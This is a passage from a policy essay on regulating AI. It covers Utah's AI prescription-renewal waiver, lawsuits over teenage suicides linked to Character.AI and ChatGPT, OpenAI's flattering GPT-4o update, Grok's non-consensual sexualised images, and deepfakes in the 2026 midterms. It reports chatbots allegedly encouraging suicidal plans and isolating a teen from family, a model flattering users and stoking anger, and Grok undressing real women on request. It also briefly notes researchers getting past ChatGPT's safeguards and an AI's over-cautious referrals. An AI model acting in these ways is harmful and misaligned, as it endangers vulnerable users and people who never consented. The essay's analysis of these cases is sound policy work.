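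### Utah's supervised waivers

Utah has tried a compromise in which the state waives a rule for one company and monitors the results. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give a company special legal terms for one to three years. In January 2026 a start-up called Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions, a task that state law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

The waiver lets the AI renew a professional's prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days, but it cannot prescribe anything new or handle addictive substances. Doctors check every renewal in the first phase, which covers the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

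Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

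At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information available. In the second phase, doctors checking a tenth of cases would see only about two of those 22. The AI would also refer about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily, so most of its mistakes would waste patients' time rather than endanger them.

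The agreement figures may be too high. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, the sample was small, and a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

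Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That would mean about 37,500 deaths a year. The programme could eventually test part of this claim by checking whether its patients are more likely to keep taking their drugs than similar people who renew prescriptions in the usual way.

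Doctors object to both the technology and how the state set up the programme. The head of Utah's medical licensing board said its members learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of them asked the state to halt it. No doctor sits on the five-member board that oversees the programme (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The state has since formed a working group with the licensing board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

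The FDA's role is also unclear. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether it had asked for the agency's permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. If the FDA stays out, the main outside check on the product will be Utah's office, which depends on Doctronic for most of its data.

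Even so, Utah has learned more about this product in five months than the country learned about Epic's model in its first three years, because the waiver required the company to report its results. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme had grown to four companies and two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

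## Chatbots, teenage users and the courts

Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, could offer teenagers a character described as a licensed therapist without anyone's permission, whereas Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its AI could renew a prescription. When the first lawsuit over a death reached court in 2024, no American law set safety duties for companion chatbots, so the family had to rely on general law, which defenders of deregulation consider enough. For more than a year afterwards, general law was almost the only legal pressure on these companies to be careful.

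### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the case could go ahead, gives her account. She says he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. Many of the app's characters insisted they were real people, and some of his conversations with them were sexual. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

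Nobody has proved these allegations. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would give her a legal claim.

Garcia also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked. She says Google refused in 2021 to release a chatbot they had built there, citing its safety policies, and the founders left to start their own company. If that is right, Google's policies protected people only briefly, because its engineers could take their skills to a company without such policies. Google later agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired the founders.

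Her main claim was strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The doctrine doesn't cover services, and Character.AI argued that its chatbot was one. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway decided that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, rather than about ideas its characters expressed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

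*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism holds for a filter against sexual messages, a design feature that makes sense only in terms of content, but not for an age check, which works the same way whatever a character writes.

Goldman also objects to the ruling that Google could be liable for supplying a component. He fears that model developers would stop letting other companies build on their models, which would strengthen the few large firms that dominate the industry. Defenders of deregulation usually make this complaint about rules set in advance, but broad liability could also strengthen large firms.

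Character.AI's other main defence was that users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbot writes. Conway let the company raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called this result unfortunate. FIRE, a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

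If a higher court agrees with these critics, families will find it harder to sue over what a chatbot writes, and liability will be a weaker substitute for advance rules. Laws that restrict a chatbot's content would face the same constitutional objection, so duties that do not depend on content, such as age checks, would matter more. Goldman thought the Constitution ruled out compulsory age checks online, but five weeks after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites.

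No higher court reviewed Conway's order. In July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, and in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms. Other courts may adopt Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

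### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

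OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). His parents must show that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial cause of his death, although suicide usually has several causes. They have better evidence than most families because the chat records preserve what ChatGPT told him, but the records can't show what he would have done if it had answered differently.

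If OpenAI's defence is right about the 100 referrals, a law that only required chatbots to refer people to a crisis line would have changed little. Requiring companies to test long conversations might have been more useful. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. The company could have measured this before release, but no law required it to.

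The parents' lawyers must also establish what counts as a defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. That test is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ladder, because people have had only a few years to form expectations of chatbots. Another common test is whether the company could have used a safer design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that this test is difficult to apply because even developers cannot trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs can avoid some of the difficulty by focusing on the software around the model, such as age checks or a feature that ends a dangerous conversation.

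Raine has moved slowly. A judge grouped it with 11 other cases in February 2026 and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still listed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question. OpenAI says it is a service. Earlier rulings on social media give that position some support, because courts have split on whether a platform can be a product.

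### How many people are at risk?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI based the estimate on real use and detailed definitions of such conversations. It warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the result a lot.

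For example, if the true share is 0.05%, and the method catches all of those people but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, the measured share will be about 0.15%, three times the true share. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only explicit signs. Sewell's last exchange with a character, as the court order quotes it, does not mention suicide directly.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will attract many people who were already in danger, including some who are looking for help. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Measuring harm requires comparing users with similar people who did not use the product, or who used a different version of it. OpenAI's figure does show how many people bad replies could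 affect. If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people every week.

Studies have found both harm and benefit, but the studies with the strongest designs involve adults. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

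The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, more than in the waiting-list group. But clinicians had helped write Therabot's training material, and staff watched for dangerous messages. The trial shows what a carefully supervised therapy chatbot can do, and Therabot is very different from an app that plays fictional characters.

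Evidence about young people is weaker. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful, although advice that seems helpful can still be bad. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and repeatedly send ChatGPT 60 risky requests, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Because the researchers were trying to get harmful replies, the result shows that the safeguards were easy to get around, but not how often real teenagers do so.

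### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users excessively, supported their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

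The new version did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the users' approval. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

No binding rule governed the release, but a legal duty to test probably would not have stopped it. OpenAI did test the update, and officials listing compulsory tests in 2024 might not have thought to include flattery. A duty to answer testers' objections in writing before release would have been more likely to help. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

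The quick correction is good evidence for the defenders. A law that made companies wait 30 days before every update could have delayed the repair, unless it exempted returning to an earlier version. But this fault was unusually easy to notice because thousands of people were posting absurd examples of it online, and a teenager's private conversations don't get that kind of attention.

User approval also proved a poor guide to safety. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a flattering model left participants more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make peace. Participants still rated its answers more highly than those of a less flattering model. A company that competes for satisfied users therefore has some reason to make its chatbot more flattering, even if this harms users.

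Adam Raine died two weeks before the withdrawn update came out, so it played no part in his death. His parents blame the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later restored.

### What made companies change?

Companies made most of their important changes before any state's chatbot law could have forced them to.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sued | Character.AI announced crisis-line messages and changes to its model for minors the same week |
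| August 2025 | Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed romantic chats with children | Meta deleted the passages, then restricted what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
| August 2025 | The Raines sued | OpenAI published planned safeguards the same day and added parental controls a month later |
| September 2025 | The FTC demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI | The companies had to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots |
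| October 2025 | California enacted SB 243 on the 13th | Character.AI announced on the 29th that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s |

These events support the claim that lawsuits and publicity can work quickly. Meta changed its guidelines after a journalist asked about them. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats went further than anything in SB 243. The ban resembled a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed two weeks earlier because he feared it would shut minors out altogether.

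But the pressures overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its ban. OpenAI must have begun work on its safeguards before the Raines sued, and California's legislature passed SB 243 before OpenAI released its parental controls. The FTC's inquiry relied on existing powers and imposed no new safety duties.

The changes also came late for the families. Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors in November 2025, 21 months after Sewell died and 13 months after his mother sued. One company's promise also does not bind its competitors, as Google's caution in 2021 had already shown. In November 2026 a North Carolina couple's suit against Google reached federal court in California. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports the couple's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot, on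 a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide.

Since January 2026, SB 243 has required every company that offers a companion chatbot in California to have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggestions for that user. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

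These duties match several of Garcia's allegations, but they might not have saved her son. A reminder every three hours is a mild interruption for someone who believes he is in love, and a company can avoid some duties by not learning its users' ages. Most of the duties cost companies little, which counts in the law's favour even if the benefit is small. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, and Colorado passed its chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026. Colorado's law came too late to have caused any change shown in the table, and nobody has yet measured whether any of these laws has reduced harm.

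### Can liability replace advance rules?

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and when suing after the few accidents that occur costs less than supervising everyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when injured people often fail to sue.

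Chatbots fit both halves of his argument. OpenAI knows far more about ChatGPT than any official, and it can pay large damages. The maker of a small companion app may have almost no money, so the threat of damages beyond its assets gives it no extra reason to be careful. Many families will also never sue, because they cannot open their child's account or do not suspect the chatbot.

Suppose a design flaw does $100 million in harm. If a quarter of the injured families sue, and half of those recover their full losses, the company pays $12.5 million. A $20 million precaution would then look like a bad investment to the company, even though it would prevent $100 million in harm. Punitive damages and bad publicity can close some of this gap, but only if the company expects them before it releases the product.

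Private settlements make the gap harder to close because they leave other companies without a ruling on which designs are unsafe, and the public may never see the evidence. But they spare families a painful trial and pay them sooner, and Garcia had every right to accept one. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts Character AI and Google's choice to settle with that of social media companies, which were then weeks from trial. Snap and TikTok also settled just before that trial began, however, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Families' federal suits against social media companies had been pending since 2022.

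Courts can act faster when someone asks them to stop a specific danger. A San Francisco judge took less than one business day to order that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). But the victim knew who threatened her and which product he used. Parents who have not read their child's conversations with a chatbot can't ask a judge to stop those conversations.

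State attorneys general can fill part of the gap because they can sue without waiting for a bereaved family to do so. On 14 October 2026 eight states followed Florida in suing OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can pursue a misleading safety claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. But similar claims are now before courts in nine states, and the rulings could differ. Liability will probably produce a patchwork like the one defenders object to in state statutes, with less warning of what each state requires.

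Advance rules can also make liability work better. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. With a clear statute, a family has less to prove about what a reasonable company would have done, and companies can read their duties beforehand instead of learning them from a jury. The family must still prove causation, and damages cannot undo a child's death.

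### The exception for children

The Trump administration accepted part of this reasoning when its December 2025 order exempted child-safety laws from the federal override it proposed. The exemption implies that liability and existing law are not always enough to protect children, and that AI companies can afford to comply with differing state laws on at least this subject.

Defenders can reply that children are a special case because they can't judge the risks or agree to them as adults can, and their parents can't watch every conversation. A general preference for waiting before regulating allows exceptions, as Thierer has long accepted. The exception for children may also have more to do with politics than principle, since few politicians want to defend a chatbot company against grieving parents.

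Even so, some of the best reasons for the exception apply to adults too. The harm is irreversible, it develops in private, and the person at risk may be unable to protect themselves. The San Francisco plaintiffs' motion describes the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A law limited to minors would not have covered the three adults, although their families make much the same claims about the same product. It would also give companies a reason to check everyone's age, which means collecting more personal information or wrongly treating some adults as children. A duty to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users of any age would avoid that problem and leave adults free to use the product.

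## Fabricated images and election videos

Unlike chatbots, which mainly endanger their users, image generators can harm people who have never used them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photos of women and asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok edited the photos and posted the results publicly from its own account. The women had not consented and could not opt out, so the argument that customers can judge a product for themselves does not apply to them.

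### The limits xAI left out

Grok's main competitors restricted editing photos of real people. xAI had once been more cautious too. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI originally told many staff to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 the company had dropped that precaution. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

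In December xAI built its editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photo in a public thread. X's filters were badly suited to catching abusive results, because they detect child abuse material largely by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly generated image has no match there. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that people might use the tools to make sexual images of children or celebrities. Gold cites a source in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and reports that three senior safety staff announced their departures shortly before the flood of images began.

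xAI's AI safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. Other important safety work rested with a small group of senior leaders, and the three who announced their departures belonged to that group.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can make its model check whether a photo contains a child and then behave more cautiously. He said such checks slow the model down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. These drawbacks seem small next to the harm, but xAI also had a commercial reason to keep Grok permissive. Downloads of the app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, although news of the scandal probably accounted for some of them. Musk said he was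 not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors, and that it refuses illegal requests.

### How many images were there?

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers, estimated the number separately. The Times's estimate is in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

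| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Share counted as sexualised | 41%, women only | 65%, including men and children |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

CCDH used an AI tool to help sort its sample. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably depicted children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled both numbers up to the full 4.6 million, which gave the widely quoted estimate of 23,338 images of children.

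The estimate of 3 million is based on a random sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is only about 30,000. The estimate for images of children is less certain because it rests on 101 cases, and another sample drawn the same way could easily have given a figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the total mixes altered photos of real people with images that Grok invented from text. The total also includes pictures that adults requested of themselves. The number of images that wronged a real person must therefore be lower than the 3 million estimate. Not every sexualised picture of a child is legally child sexual abuse material, though Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a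 Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, uses that term for all 23,000.

Even if only one in twenty of the images in CCDH's estimate showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have made 150,000 such images in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What governments did

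X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which sharply cut the number of images. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. By then several governments had acted or threatened to act.

| Place | First steps | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January | Still open in October, with no provisional finding |
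| EU | The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January | Unresolved in early December, while a new ban on "nudification" had just taken effect |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok from 10 January onwards | All three had restored access by early February, after promises of better safeguards |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and lawyers for minors sued xAI on 16 March | Grok stayed available, and xAI faced further accusations in court in September |

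The countries that blocked Grok got promises within weeks, but the blocks also cut off everyone who used it for ordinary purposes. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described "limited government intervention" in the United States nearly three weeks after the surge in sexualized images began.

Britain and the EU both had binding rules, so critics of deregulation can't simply blame a missing one. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act had required X to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering intimate image abuse. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle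 found that X had filed three annual reports under that law without mentioning Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

That is a failure of enforcement. X wrote its own risk assessment and decided what to leave out, and regulators did not force a correction before the images appeared. Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce the law it has before adding more. She also describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement, so American deregulation may also weaken rules in other countries.

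Britain's Online Safety Act has a gap too. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that on 3 February Ofcom placed xAI itself outside its jurisdiction in the case. The Act covers content that users share with each other, including AI images. But according to the law firm Katten, a chatbot can fall outside the Act if people talk only to it, it does not search multiple websites, and it cannot generate pornography. A company may therefore have different duties for the same image tool on a social network and in a separate app.

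In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints. It had also found that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X, which X fixed immediately. Ofcom attributed that fault to specific conditions unrelated to the reports about Grok, but the episode shows that an investigation can lead to changes before there is a verdict.

The best evidence that law affected Grok comes from xAI's own restrictions. PBS reported that X would use geo-blocking to stop Grok from making images of people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app after the announcement. The company could plainly block these images, and it chose where to do so partly according to each country's law.

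The guardrail did not work well. The security company Malwarebytes describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts framed as real abuse. With the new limits in place, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and five days later for 29 of 43, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website in June, and that these disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

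The EU then banned such tools directly. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban, an amendment to the AI Act, covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The second part would apply to a general image generator like Grok. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

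On 2 December, the ban's first day, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis's team uploaded an AI-generated photo of a person who does not exist to ten sites. None rejected it, and six returned a nude image for free. It is too early to judge the ban, but these sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and many of them need only a consent checkbox to claim that they comply. xAI has offices, revenue and a reputation that a regulator can threaten, but an anonymous site running a free open-weight model may have none of these, so regulators may get further by pressing the companies it depends on for hosting and advertising.

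### The Take It Down Act

The United States did have one new federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, four months after he revoked his predecessor's order on AI. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. This ban took effect immediately, and the penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image, and make reasonable efforts to remove copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so X had no duty under the Act to take anything down in January 2026.

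Most of Grok's images would probably have fallen outside the Act anyway. Its definition covers nudity, sexually explicit conduct and sexual fluids on a person's body, so it leaves out an image in which Grok put a woman in a bikini, even though the image humiliates her. The Act also punishes publishing images rather than creating them, and it doesn't require makers of image generators to build safeguards. Grok posted the images from its own account, so it is unclear whether a court would treat the user or xAI as the publisher, and prosecutors would have to show that the publisher acted knowingly.

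A removal duty that applied in January would have helped some victims. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. It also found that after X removed a post, the image often remained available at its direct address. But a victim has to find each image before she can report it, and Grok was posting about 190 sexualised images a minute. The EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures suits this harm better because it applies before the image exists.

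Free-speech groups have also criticised the removal process. A platform with 48 hours to decide will often find it safer to delete a picture than to check the complaint, and the Act sets no specific penalty for a false complaint. A politician could use the process to remove an embarrassing but genuine photo. Victims cannot sue under the Act. On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let them sue over sexual deepfakes, and sent it to the House.

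### AI in the 2026 midterms

Politicians are much harder to protect from fabricated images than private citizens, because mocking them is part of politics. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an ad in which a fabricated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said in a print interview. During the midterm campaign, another video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that never took place.

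Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to a count Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*). That was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple sounds alarming mainly because the 2024 total it implies is so small, about $60,000 or less. That total probably reflects both how few AI-made ads there were and how few were identified. AI ads made up less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the whole election cycle.

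Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them had no disclosure of this. But campaigns used AI for many purposes, including replacing stock footage. A generated shot of a wheat field doesn't mislead viewers about a candidate, so an undisclosed video isn't necessarily deceptive.

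**Federal agencies.** Two agencies considered rules before the 2024 election, but neither adopted any. In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission to apply its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deceptive AI ads. The commission declined to write a new rule in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation stating that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This fits the defenders' argument that existing law already covers AI, but the ban is narrow. It mainly stops a candidate's campaign from pretending to speak for an opponent. An attack ad with fake footage may not violate it if the ad names its sponsor, and the ban mostly doesn't cover groups independent of any candidate. The commission lost its quorum in May 2025 and cannot make rules without one.

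In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring television and radio stations to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. It never adopted the proposal, which would not have covered ads that appear only online. Broadcasters can do little by themselves, since federal law bars them from censoring a candidate's own ads.

The same agency did act quickly on phone calls. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within three weeks the commission declared that a 1991 robocall law covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. A jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. The commission could act quickly because the law already covered calls using an "artificial" voice, but no equally suitable statute exists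 for video.

### Did state disclosure laws work?

By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in election messages, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most require a label, and a few ban certain deepfakes. If the laws work, unlabeled deepfakes should be less common in those states.

Wesleyan's 70% is a national figure, so it doesn't show whether state laws matter. Dividing the 220 videos by state would help only if the laws had a large effect. Suppose half the videos came from states with a law, and 80% were undisclosed in the other states. A 60% rate in states with a law would be good evidence that the laws matter, but a 75% rate could easily be chance, because with 110 videos in each group, random variation alone can produce a gap of about ten points.

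The comparison would also need to leave out videos that no law covers. State laws usually apply only to deceptive depictions of real people, and often only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Someone who posted an unlabelled video in June, or used AI only for scenery, may have complied with the law even in a strict state. An online video reaches every state, so a national group may label all its videos or none.

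Campaigns have a reason to avoid labels. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues added labels based on state laws to political ads and found that viewers thought less of the candidate who had made the ad. That penalty may deter deception, but it also falls on a small campaign that used AI to save money on harmless footage.

Labels protect viewers less reliably. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Many of those warned were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. So even if everyone complied with state disclosure laws, deepfakes would still do some harm.

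### Do fabricated videos change votes?

Spending and view counts measure exposure, and the claim that exposure changes votes is the least supported part of the fears about AI. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential race and found that an ordinary political ad moved voting intentions by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. If a deepfake had the same effect on 200,000 viewers, and the effect lasted until election day, it would shift about 1,400 votes. That could decide a close House race, but so could an ordinary attack ad shown to the same people.

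Whether deepfakes deserve special rules therefore depends on whether they persuade better than older kinds of falsehood. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this on about 5,700 Americans by inventing political scandals and presenting them as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half the participants believed the fake videos, and about as many believed the same scandals presented as audio or text.

Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections in 2024 and found that half were not made to deceive. For the rest, they argued, someone could have produced a similar deception cheaply without AI. The Slovak recording from 2023 is the case people most often cite as decisive. It appeared two days before the vote, and the party it targeted lost by about five points. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that nobody has shown that it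 changed the result, and that established Slovak politicians were already spreading plenty of disinformation.

There is also no sign of a large effect in the 2026 midterms. Republican groups ran about nine-tenths of the AI ads, but the election went well for Democrats. If AI ads could swing elections by themselves, their effect should have been clearer, though Republicans might have done worse without them.

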